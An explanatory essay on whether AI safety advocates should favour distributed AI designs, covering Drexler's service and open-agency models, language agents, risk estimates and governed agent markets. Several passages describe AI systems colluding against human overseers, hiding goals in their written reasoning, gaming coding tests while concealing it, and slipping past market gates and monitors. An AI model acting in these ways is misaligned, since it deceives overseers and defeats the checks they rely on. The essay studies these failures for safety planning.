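# Should AI Safety Advocates Push for Distributed AI Systems?

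## What it would mean to steer AI toward distributed designs

Developers can build a capable AI system in two broad ways. In a monolithic system, one model has the general ability and acts as a single agent. In a distributed system, several models or agents divide the work and exchange messages, regardless of who owns them. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, think distributed designs are safer and that people who share their concerns should use what influence they have to make these designs standard. Other researchers expect distributed designs to be less safe, or doubt that anyone outside a few companies can influence which designs are used.

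In this debate, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts agents, which can work alone for minutes or hours, with chatbots, whose exchanges are usually short and self-contained. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that feeds the model prompts, stores its notes and passes on its outputs. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose joint behaviour depends on how they interact.

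Steering AI toward distributed designs means changing which designs become common and how soon, which doesn't require banning anything. For example, a funder could pay for better tools to coordinate small agents, or a standards body could ask for a readable record of the messages between agents. How much such measures can influence the industry is a separate question.

### One financial report, two designs

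Suppose an investor wants a financial analysis of a company. In the monolithic design, one agent searches for the company's filings, reads them, writes code to work out the trends and drafts the text. Anyone checking the system would have one model to test.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) divide the same job among four agents. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the market news to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone.

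The designs differ in where a person can inspect the work and intervene. B passes its work to C, and C to D, in messages that the operator can log, check or block. A monolithic agent's calls to a search engine or a code interpreter are also visible, but its interpretation of a figure between those calls happens inside one model. However, the group can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. If C misreads a table and passes on only the number, D has nothing to check it against.

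Tomašev and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, and their four agents are artificially limited. An ordinary agent in 2026 has a browser, a document reader and a code interpreter, and can do all four jobs. For a task of this size, then, the developer can choose between using one agent and using four.

### Three things that people call "distributed"

The word covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the division of work.

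A distributed design can mean modules inside one product. OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that routes Dots' tasks to different underlying models, mainly to avoid running everything on its expensive GPT-6 Astra. The user still deals with a single assistant. OpenAI says one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

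A distributed design can also mean many copies of one model, or many agents of one make, run by a single company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he wants "billions of Muses in a network at scale", Muse being Meta's rival to Dots. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, reported the plan and noted that nobody outside Meta yet knows what the collaboration would consist of. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents from one base model can exchange information at very high bandwidth and are less likely to be at odds with one another. But any flaw in the model is present in every copy.

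A distributed design can also be a market in which agents with different makers and owners trade with one another, coordinated by prices and contracts instead of an orchestrator. The beginnings of this are visible in shopping. Meta's agent Muse already buys things for its users, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) announced a version for small businesses, which gives sellers agents too. If a shopper's Muse bought from a shop's Muse, the owners would have opposed interests but their agents would share a maker, so even this would be only halfway to an open market. Some proposals would confine trade among agents to a sandbox economy, a market separated to some degree from the human one.

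Dividing work among AI agents does not by itself divide ownership or control of them. A company can split a task among a thousand agents and still own them all, write their instructions and switch them off together.

An argument for one distributed arrangement therefore does not carry over to another. Modules inside one firm's product can provide readable hand-overs, but AI systems need different owners if they are to act as a check on the powerful. Meta's network would not provide that check, even with billions of agents.

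### Differential development

The idea that advocates might favour one technology over another, instead of trying to stop or slow everything, is known as "differential technological development". Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to the survival of humanity. He started from the premise that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. Bans get broken, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he argued that people can affect how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, sensors and protective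 gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's own list shows how hard it can be to sort technologies into those to promote and those to slow down. He included superintelligence among the technologies that seemed especially worth promoting because, he reasoned, humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers. Many people who accept his principle would now list it among the technologies to slow down.

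Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed the idea for a wider research and policy audience. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), names three kinds of technology to bring forward: defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes. Its model case is climate policy, where governments sped up the development of low-emission technologies. A solar farm, for example, does a coal plant's job with less harm rather than making the plant cleaner.

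Favoring one AI architecture over another would be differential development of this substituting kind. The investor who wants a financial report can get it from one general agent or from a group of limited ones. If the group is safer, and advocates can make it cheaper, better or available sooner, buyers may choose it without any ban on the general agent. Sandbrink et al.'s approach requires that someone can anticipate a technology's effects and alter its timing. Distributed AI has to meet both conditions, and it also has to replace the riskier design. If developers just take the better orchestration tools and put their most powerful general model at every position in the network, the world would have both technologies and the substitution would have failed.

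### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in distributed AI comes from the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, which holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Each agent in the network would pass the tasks it does badly to one with more skill or better tools.

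Their reasons are mostly economic. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. That demand supports many specialised agents, along with routers that direct work to them. Scaffolding also favours specialisation, since software that makes an agent better at one kind of work often makes it worse at others. Shared communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at distributing tasks. It might also happen without a central orchestrator.

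An earlier version of this idea appears in Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing superintelligence*, which described advanced AI as a collection of services. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise envisions societies of agents and people rather than a single, enormous mind. It compares these societies to ancient bureaucracies, in which a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. The position paper *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing on theoretical grounds that systems of agents can outperform a single scaled-up model.

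The evidence so far is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues based their argument partly on the weakness of individual agents, writing that most could not manage software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. That limit has since moved. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They found that the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This measures tasks delegated, not tasks completed, but people would be unlikely to keep delegating day-long work to a tool that always failed at it. The more a single agent can do, the less reason there is to expect general ability to appear in a network first.

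Specialisation has also been shallower than the hypothesis suggests. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that the "specialists" in today's agent groups are often one generalist model with different prompts, and that the groups often gain more from working in parallel than from differences in skill. They leave open whether a group of identical models can achieve more than its size alone would explain. This weakens the argument from missing skills more than it weakens the economic argument, since OpenAI's routing of Dots to cheaper models is the behaviour that Tomašev and colleagues describe, though inside one firm.

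The patchwork AGI hypothesis is a forecast and steering is a recommendation, so neither implies the other. Someone can expect a patchwork AGI and dread it because it might arrive unnoticed. Someone else can think that laboratories are on course to build one dominant agent and, for that reason, want advocates to push for distributed designs. If the forecast is certain to come true, pushing for it is wasted effort, so steering is most useful when the outcome is still open.

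### How far agents are already in use

Personal agents reached a mass market only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Zuckerberg told investors that about a quarter of the people who have created a Muse now use it every day, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language article *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). Meta is adding capacity to serve over a billion people within a few years.

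OpenAI unveiled Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Individual users at first needed a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

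Agents for work have a longer record. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. Johnston and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and paid contractors with access to the company's usage data, found that weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January. Adoption was very uneven. Fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI, where staff face no limits on use and know the tools unusually well.

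Only a minority of users still run several agents at once. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more at the same time at some point in a week. According to Antoine Buteau's summary of the study, roughly two thirds of outside users ran no concurrent sessions, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff managed five or more. These figures count all agents that one person runs side by side, including those that fix unrelated bugs and never exchange a message. Such agents are not a multi-agent system, so the figures don't show how often agents work together.

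Any effort to steer AI toward distributed designs has to start from what companies already do. They divide work among models and among agents, mainly to save money and time, and they keep the results under their own control. Trade between agents with different makers and owners would do the most to change who holds power, but it is the least developed of these three arrangements.

### Three answers

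People who have considered what to do next fall into roughly three camps. Some would promote distributed designs because they think humans would be in a stronger position with limited agents whose hand-overs are visible, or with many owners who can check one another, than with one general agent.

Others would prepare for a world of many agents without trying to bring it about. Tomašev and colleagues mostly take this position. They want rules, monitoring and insulated markets in place because a patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone planning it.

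The remaining camp would rather have few systems and inspect them well. Tomašev and colleagues make part of this case themselves. If AGI came as a single agent from one institution, its developers could in principle measure its abilities, study its alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) and add safeguards before release. A patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival at which to do any of this. Advocates can combine preparation with either of the other answers, but they can't easily promote agent networks while keeping the number of powerful systems small. An advocate with one budget and a few contacts in the laboratories will have to choose between those two goals.

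## The case for building AI from separate, readable parts

People can read the messages that pass between separate AI components, but they can't yet reliably read a large neural network's plans from its billions of internal numbers. Eric Drexler has built two proposals on this idea. The earlier one limits each component's task, and the later one separates planning, judging and acting. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini would instead keep an agent's goals and plans in text files outside the neural network. These designs are safer only to the extent that the text matches what the system does.

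### Comprehensive AI Services

Between 2016 and 2018, Drexler wrote the documents that became *Reframing superintelligence*. At the time, people discussing advanced AI often pictured a single agent that pursues a goal and improves itself until nobody can stop it. He thought this picture was based too much on human minds. People value AI for the tasks it can do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, which Drexler calls services. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, is a collection of systems that can together perform practically any task, including building new systems.

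Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and is then finished. Deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would make it better, so it could know far more than any human. But acquiring more computers or resisting shutdown would not help it translate the current sentence, and training that rewards efficiency as well as quality would discourage it from using computation for anything else. Many fears about powerful AI are based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals about the long-term future, which a system with a bounded task does not have, however intelligent it is.

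Drexler proposes that services could also keep supplying new abilities, a job that might seem to require a general agent. Some services would interpret what a client wants and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose, build and test designs, and others would monitor the finished product and collect feedback for the next version. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the technology could improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. The services could deliver agents as products, but the process would not require one.

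The safety benefit comes partly from separating development from use, which lets developers test a finished product that doesn't change after release. Developers can also control a component without understanding its inner workings, because they decide what information it receives, what it retains between jobs and how much computing power it gets. They can have rival components do the same job and compare the results.

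Drexler did not claim that building AI from separate services would make it safe. He thought somebody would probably use services that can build anything to build a dangerous agent, unless others acted to prevent it. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he wanted more research on whether interacting services might start to behave like an agent. Critics expect competition to merge the services into unified agents.

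His claim about incentives has held up less well. He argued that general agents "offer no compelling value" over a set of services, yet millions of people have signed up for general assistants such as Muse. But OpenAI routes Dots' tasks to different models, so what looks like one assistant can have several systems behind it.

### Open agencies

Large language models upset another part of the 2019 picture. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. In a later essay, Drexler therefore proposed dividing roles instead of abilities. He contrasts a unitary agent, which holds its own goals, plans internally and acts on its plans, with an "open agency", in which different systems plan, evaluate and act under human direction. Building a factory is one of his examples of a suitable task. It might go like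 this:

1. People write down the goal, the budget and the constraints. They give these to several generative models, each of which drafts several plans. Most of the drafts will be thrown away.
2. Other models criticise the drafts. One might look for hidden costs and another for safety hazards.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these evaluations.
4. Task-focused agents carry out the plan in small steps. An agent that buys steel has a budget and a schedule, and no say in the design of the factory.
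5. Separate systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan as they learn more.

The same powerful model could fill every role. As Drexler puts it, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This makes the scheme, which he also calls a role architecture, much easier to build than a collection of narrow specialists. Adding a critic may take only another prompt, and the extra check uses computing time rather than a salaried worker.

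He gives several reasons this would be safer than one agent with the same abilities. A goal-driven agent may defend its goal against change, while people can change a planning model's goal by editing the prompt. Limits on time and money leave less room for gathering power. People direct the work throughout, whereas they might get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent. The planning model also has to write its plans down so that other components can act on them.

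Some of these advantages don't depend on dividing the work, since an owner can also give a single agent a budget and a deadline. The need to write plans down depends more on that division, because the agent buying the steel can't use a plan that exists only in the planner's internal activity. People can also reject a plan that is badly explained. The scheme also tolerates faults. Drexler assumes components that usually do roughly what people intend, and he relies on small steps and repeated review to limit the damage when they don't.

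Separating the roles takes time, so it suits projects that take weeks better than tasks that need split-second decisions. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be the better choice for driving a car or playing a board game. He also acknowledges that dangerous agents built by other people would exist alongside open agencies, and that controlling them may take human coordination that is hard to achieve.

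### Could the parts collude?

An open agency needs critics that will expose a bad plan. If the planner and the critics shared a goal that their owners did not, they could approve one another's work. Some researchers dismissed the idea of AI systems checking one another for this reason. In *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler answered them by considering a hard case, a set of superhuman question-answering systems, any of which might deceive people, and asking what would make it easy or difficult for them to conspire.

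| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A design choice that helps |
|---|---|---|
| few systems need to take part | many systems need to take part | get competing answers from several systems |
| it can succeed without everyone | one defector ruins it | let any critic raise the alarm |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict | set proposers and critics against each other |
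| they interact repeatedly and see one another's actions | each decides once, mostly unobserved | start each job from a fixed copy with no memory |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack much of this knowledge | give each system only the information it needs |

Engineers have other reasons to make most of these choices. For example, using several competing proposals and several critics tends to produce better answers. When a system is built this way, a component that might lie can't predict whether the next critic will go along with it, and it won't still be running to help that critic in return. Drexler concluded that adding more untrusted systems can make the whole more trustworthy.

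His critics imagine twenty systems, all far more intelligent than their designers, each of which would do better if they all cooperated against humans than if they exposed one another. The designers are relying on these systems not to find a way to cooperate. The systems might not even need to exchange messages, since each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. Humans could not join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough. The systems would not need similar goals either, since two systems that want unrelated things can still divide the gains. Only exactly opposite goals would leave them nothing to divide, and a developer who could set goals that precisely would hardly need one AI to police another.

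Defenders reply that this objection assumes every component is a mind with lasting preferences about the world. A system whose only goal is to finish a translation gains nothing from conspiring. *Reframing superintelligence* also addresses the worst case, in which every system works out that others like it exist. Drexler argues that such capable systems would also work out that some of the others are judges and competitors unlike themselves, and that lying would be risky. He quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that nobody had yet made an explicit argument for robust collusion whose assumptions he could assess. In January 2025, Drexler was still arguing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that people can use advanced AI to make AI safe without having to trust it.

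Neither side has a proof. The dispute depends largely on whether very capable systems will have lasting goals even when developers give them short, bounded tasks. It also depends on how many systems are involved. A reader could accept Drexler's argument for a large and varied group of systems and still expect two superhuman systems to collude when they debate in front of a human judge.

Many of today's agent groups would not meet Drexler's conditions. Genewein and colleagues observed that the supposed specialists are often one model with different prompts, so they have nearly identical histories. An assistant that remembers its user for months also loses the protection of a fresh start. Anyone who relies on Drexler's argument should therefore ask developers for varied models and short memories, not just several agents.

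### Language agents and three problems of training

Drexler regards agents built on language models as opaque and unitary, and doubts that they are the best starting point for safe AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take nearly the opposite view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a paper first circulated in 2023. They use "language agent" to mean a language model with scaffolding that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary files. The model reasons from those sentences and writes its conclusions back into the files.

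Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with such agents. Each agent began with a written backstory, and the software added its experiences to a running record. The language model scored these memories by importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. An observer could have looked in his files to see why he kept bringing up the election.

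Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems. One is reward misspecification, in which developers train a system with a reward that fails to capture what they want. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Developers can tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and its model doesn't treat flipping a brick as stacking it.

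In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with few chests and many keys, the agents kept collecting keys as if keys were valuable in themselves. Another agent had learned to look for a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. The agent could not have learned from training whether colour or shape mattered, because the two always went together, but a person can tell a language agent which one matters.

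The third problem is uninterpretability, the difficulty of understanding in human terms why a neural network produces a given output. For example, a single artificial neuron may store information about both dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model inside a language agent remains opaque. But human brains are opaque at that level too, and people still explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. A language agent's behaviour can be explained the same way because its beliefs and desires are written down.

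The solutions to the first two problems are less complete than they look. A language agent understands an instruction about bricks because developers trained its model, partly with rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that models trained on human approval tend to adjust their answers to match users' likely views. They also note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model meant to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. Any such fault in the model would affect every agent built on it.

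Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a future model that develops its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be hard to do from inside a language agent, because the model isn't told that its outputs steer an agent and its weights don't change while the agent runs. It would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory files, where people could read it. Developers could also use an older model to grade every plan for danger. The 2023 version of the paper still does not recommend making agents more capable. They suggest that building no agents at all may be safer, and that if people do invest in agents, they should choose language agents.

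### What the risk estimate depends on

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much this design would improve safety. They start from a 2021 calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the route to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. If someone builds AGI, four steps remain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make the first and third of these "very substantially" less likely and the second moderately less likely, and they give two examples of what those words could mean.

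| Step | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than similar AGI without that property | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
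| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They conclude that language agents should lower the estimate by about a factor of ten, but neither example gives that figure. The large cuts lower the risk by a factor of about 200, and the modest ones by a factor of about five. For a tenfold reduction with step 2 cut by a quarter, as in the modest example, steps 1 and 3 would each have to fall to about 0.15.

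In the large-cuts example, the cuts to steps 1 and 3 account equally for nearly all of the reduction in risk. Restoring step 2 to 0.65 raises the final risk from 0.05% to only 0.1%. Restoring either step 1 or step 3 to 0.40 raises it to about 0.5%, and restoring both raises it to 4.9%, about half of Carlsmith's original figure. The cut to step 1 assumes that people can easily give a language agent the right goal, and the cut to step 3 assumes that they can catch an agent with the wrong goal by reading its files.

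These two cuts overlap, so multiplying them in full partly counts the same benefit twice. Step 3 matters only if steps 1 and 2 have gone badly and an agent is seeking power despite its developers' efforts. If the agent had written its intentions openly in its files, its developers would have had a good chance of noticing and fixing the problem during testing. The agents that reach step 3 are therefore more likely to be those whose files don't reveal what they are doing, and reading the files helps least with those agents.

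The estimate also depends on which designs developers use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their revised numbers include the chance that AGI will not be a language agent. If other designs keep Carlsmith's 0.40 at step 1, an overall figure of 0.04 requires at least 90% confidence that AGI will be a language agent, even if step 1 could never happen with language agents. That assumption was bold in 2023, but it looks more reasonable now that most agents are language models with scaffolding. The spread of these agents helps only if their text still contains the goals and plans that drive them.

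### Where an agent's goals come from

An agent built on a language model can get its tendency to pursue goals from several sources. The model may be imitating a person or character from its training text. Developers may have added the tendency through finetuning, which is further training to improve a model at some task. Or they may have written it into the scaffolding, the software around the model, which can give the model a goal, ask for a plan and send each step of the plan back as a new prompt.

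Safety researchers have argued that the scaffolding is by far the safest of these sources. When developers write the agent's goal into the scaffolding, they know what it is and can change it by editing a sentence. The agent's deliberation also passes through text that people can read. Finetuning for success at a task, by contrast, selects whatever internal habits lead to success, and people may not know what goals come with them. Combining the two sources can also cause problems, because an agent that acquired hidden goals through finetuning might have reason to misrepresent its thinking in the text that the scaffolding stores.

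Under this approach, developers would finetune models for honesty and accuracy in individual answers, but not for effectiveness at getting things done in the world. They would also avoid heavy automated searches for the scaffolding that scores best on one fixed task, because such a search could select for goals that nobody wrote down.

Experience in AI research counts against this advice. General methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with hand-built structure, so developers who train the whole agent for results may pull ahead. Developers could respond by using the extra computing power to search only among designs that people can understand. Such designs might be less efficient, and someone would have to accept that loss.

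In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) return to the older idea of limiting what each component can do. They borrow from the study of human organisations, which get reliable results by dividing responsibility. An agent that chooses among many software tools has to understand all of them, so it needs a highly capable model. They argue that such a model raises the chance of misaligned behaviour. Software providers could instead run agents that know their own tools. The user's agent would then only need to explain the task to them, which a weaker model could do. Another version assigns planning, retrieval and checking to separate agents, which developers can adjust one at a time.

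The way developers divide the work among agents affects how easily they can inspect it. In a medical system, for example, each agent could represent a speciality, and the system could pick suitable experts and let them debate a diagnosis. If each agent instead handles one stage of a fixed procedure, the work follows a predictable path, so people can trace an error stage by stage and check that the system followed the rules.

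This argument rests on an analogy, not on an experiment showing that teams of weaker models are safer. Xian and colleagues also report that agent systems are considerably easier to manipulate than single models, because they are decentralised and sensitive to defective parts. They warn that adding agents also adds ways for coordination to fail. Still, a weak component that goes wrong can do less harm than a strong model confined to a narrow role.

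### When the text stops matching the behaviour

The language agents of 2023 relied heavily on scaffolding to turn a model into an agent. The scaffolding prompted the model for a plan, stored the plan and returned it to the model at the right moment. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, and have also trained them directly on tasks that require many steps. Much of the planning has therefore moved from the scaffolding into the model. The argument about where goals come from implies that planning is more dangerous there.

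Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer to the worry about secret goals relies on the model not knowing that its outputs steer an agent. This answer is weaker when developers have trained the model to use tools, with instructions that describe those tools, because the model then has plenty of evidence of what its outputs do.

The reasoning itself is still text that people can read, but there were early signs that it could mislead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues put hints about the answer into their prompts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning that supported the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4, found no such errors and were not very concerned.

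OpenAI published stronger evidence in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large drop in cheating. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

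As a rough illustration of step 3 of the risk estimate, suppose a monitor catches every case the model mentions and no others. If the model left 10% of cases unmentioned, the monitor would cut the risk by a factor of 10, as in the large-cuts example. If a penalty on the reasoning raised that share to 40%, the monitor would cut the risk by a factor of only 2.5. Cheating on a coding task differs from trying to seize power, and a system with something serious to hide might hide it better. But the value of readable text clearly depends on how developers train the model that writes it.

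Messages between components may be a more reliable guide to what an AI system will do than a model's private reasoning, because other components need those messages to do their work. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but a planner has to specify the material, quantity and price for a purchasing agent to buy steel. Anyone who reads that order can see what the system is about to do, though not necessarily why. Every line of a plan could be accurate and the plan could still serve an unstated purpose, so Drexler wants critics to compare several plans against the goal that people set.

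Training could also make these messages misleading or hard to read. If developers penalise messages that look bad, the components may learn to make their messages look acceptable. If developers train a whole team of agents together only on the team's results, nothing rewards the agents for keeping their messages understandable to people. Advocates who want readable parts would therefore need to ask developers to log the messages between components, train the components separately, and keep the monitor's verdicts on the messages out of training.

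## The case for placing agents in a governed market

A developer who builds an AI system from separate parts can log every message between them. When those parts are agents owned by different companies, no single developer has the full record or can change how all the agents behave. Researchers at Google DeepMind have therefore proposed governing the market where agents trade, with conditions for entry, records of every deal, penalties and a way to halt trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described what such a market could look like. Three months later, an overlapping team set out safety rules for it in *Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper that proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

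### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues use a holiday booking to show how agents might trade in a sandbox economy, a market partly separate from the human one. Two people ask their assistants to book a holiday, and both assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same dates. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants negotiate through a booking agent. One gives way and is paid in a currency made for agents, which it can later spend on something that matters more to its user.

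People can build an economy of AI agents deliberately, or it can emerge because many companies happen to adopt agents. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents simply take part in the human economy | Some separation arises by accident, for example because people and agents find it hard to pay one another |
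| Intentional | A designed market with controlled crossing points | A sealed market for safe experiments |

A completely sealed market would be useless for ordinary business, since agents that can't reach the outside can't book a room. Designers therefore have to choose how many connections to the outside to allow and how to control each one. One control is a separate currency that people can exchange for ordinary money only within limits, which makes a crash among the agents less likely to reach anyone's savings. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents for higher-risk industries may first have to pass tests in a sealed market.

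Without a change of course, the researchers expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with a permeable boundary between it and the human economy. Muse and Dots already make purchases for their users. The researchers call permeability a design variable that people can control, but add that no single actor controls it. A shop that turns agents away may lose sales to one that lets them in, so the boundary stays open. Closing it would take an agreement among competing companies or a regulator with authority over all of them.

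### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection. The innermost layer is the market's own rules and incentives. The second sets conditions for entry: each agent must resist manipulation, stop when an authorised overseer interrupts it, run in a separate container and be individually aligned. In the third, human overseers and automated tools look for trouble that the rules did not prevent, such as a cluster of agents that suddenly starts solving problems none of its members could solve before. The outermost layer consists of liability law, technical standards, insurance and international agreements.

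Each of the design's four layers is expected to miss some harmful schemes. If each missed one in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one scheme in 10,000 would get past all four. But if all four relied on the same language model to judge behaviour, a scheme that exploited that model's blind spot could get past every layer at once. Tomašev and colleagues are therefore confident in the design only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

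They write that a multi-agent system "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, which is their most useful claim for advocates of distributed AI. Overseers can record and restrict transactions between agents, whereas the developers of a single AGI have to align internal reasoning that they can't see directly. The claim comes at the end of a list of emergency controls that includes firewalls between sub-markets, caps on computing resources and the power to disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

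The claim depends on somebody having built those controls. The second layer also still requires every agent to be individually aligned, though a market gives overseers something extra to act on if that alignment fails. Elsewhere in the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues concede that responsibility is hard to trace among many agents and that centralised oversight may not be possible.

### Gates, identity and reputation

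Gates control agents' contact with anything outside the market. Agents read external data only through vetted interfaces, and a person checks consequential outputs, such as payments or code, before they affect real systems. The operator and its customers wait longer for results and pay the reviewers' wages. The gates should stop a powerful agent from copying its abilities elsewhere and stop outsiders from manipulating agents with poisoned web pages.

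Tomašev and colleagues call the weakness of this arrangement the leakage problem. The market is valuable because its agents can affect the world, but every channel they use to do so can also let harm out. Human checks are also hard to scale. If agents made 100,000 payments a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the operator would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. It would probably check only large payments, and an agent could then split a large payment into small ones. The researchers propose starting with narrow, well-defined uses and learning which gates work.

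The market checks identity at entry. Each agent receives an identifier that nobody can forge, and the market links it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The link extends to any agents it helps create. Owners have to register and, more importantly, are liable for what their agents do. The rule should prevent anonymous harm and stop an expelled agent from returning under a new name. A market that gives each person something, such as a starting budget, also needs proof that one person isn't posing as thousands. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions iris scans and networks of people who vouch for one another.

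Identity lets an agent build a reputation. After a successful sale, a marketplace can issue the seller's agent a signed digital credential. The next buyer's agent checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the marketplace that issued it. If an agent breaks trust, the market can revoke its credentials, freeze its deposits and flag its past deals for investigation. Its owner then loses business, which should make a quick swindle less attractive than continued honest trade. But colluding agents could build good records by trading in circles, so Tomašev and colleagues also want software that searches the network of transactions for such patterns.

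### How large a stake has to be

For high-consequence tasks, the DeepMind team proposes that the agent's owner pay a deposit, or stake, into escrow before the work begins. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the money goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Otherwise, the owner gets it back.

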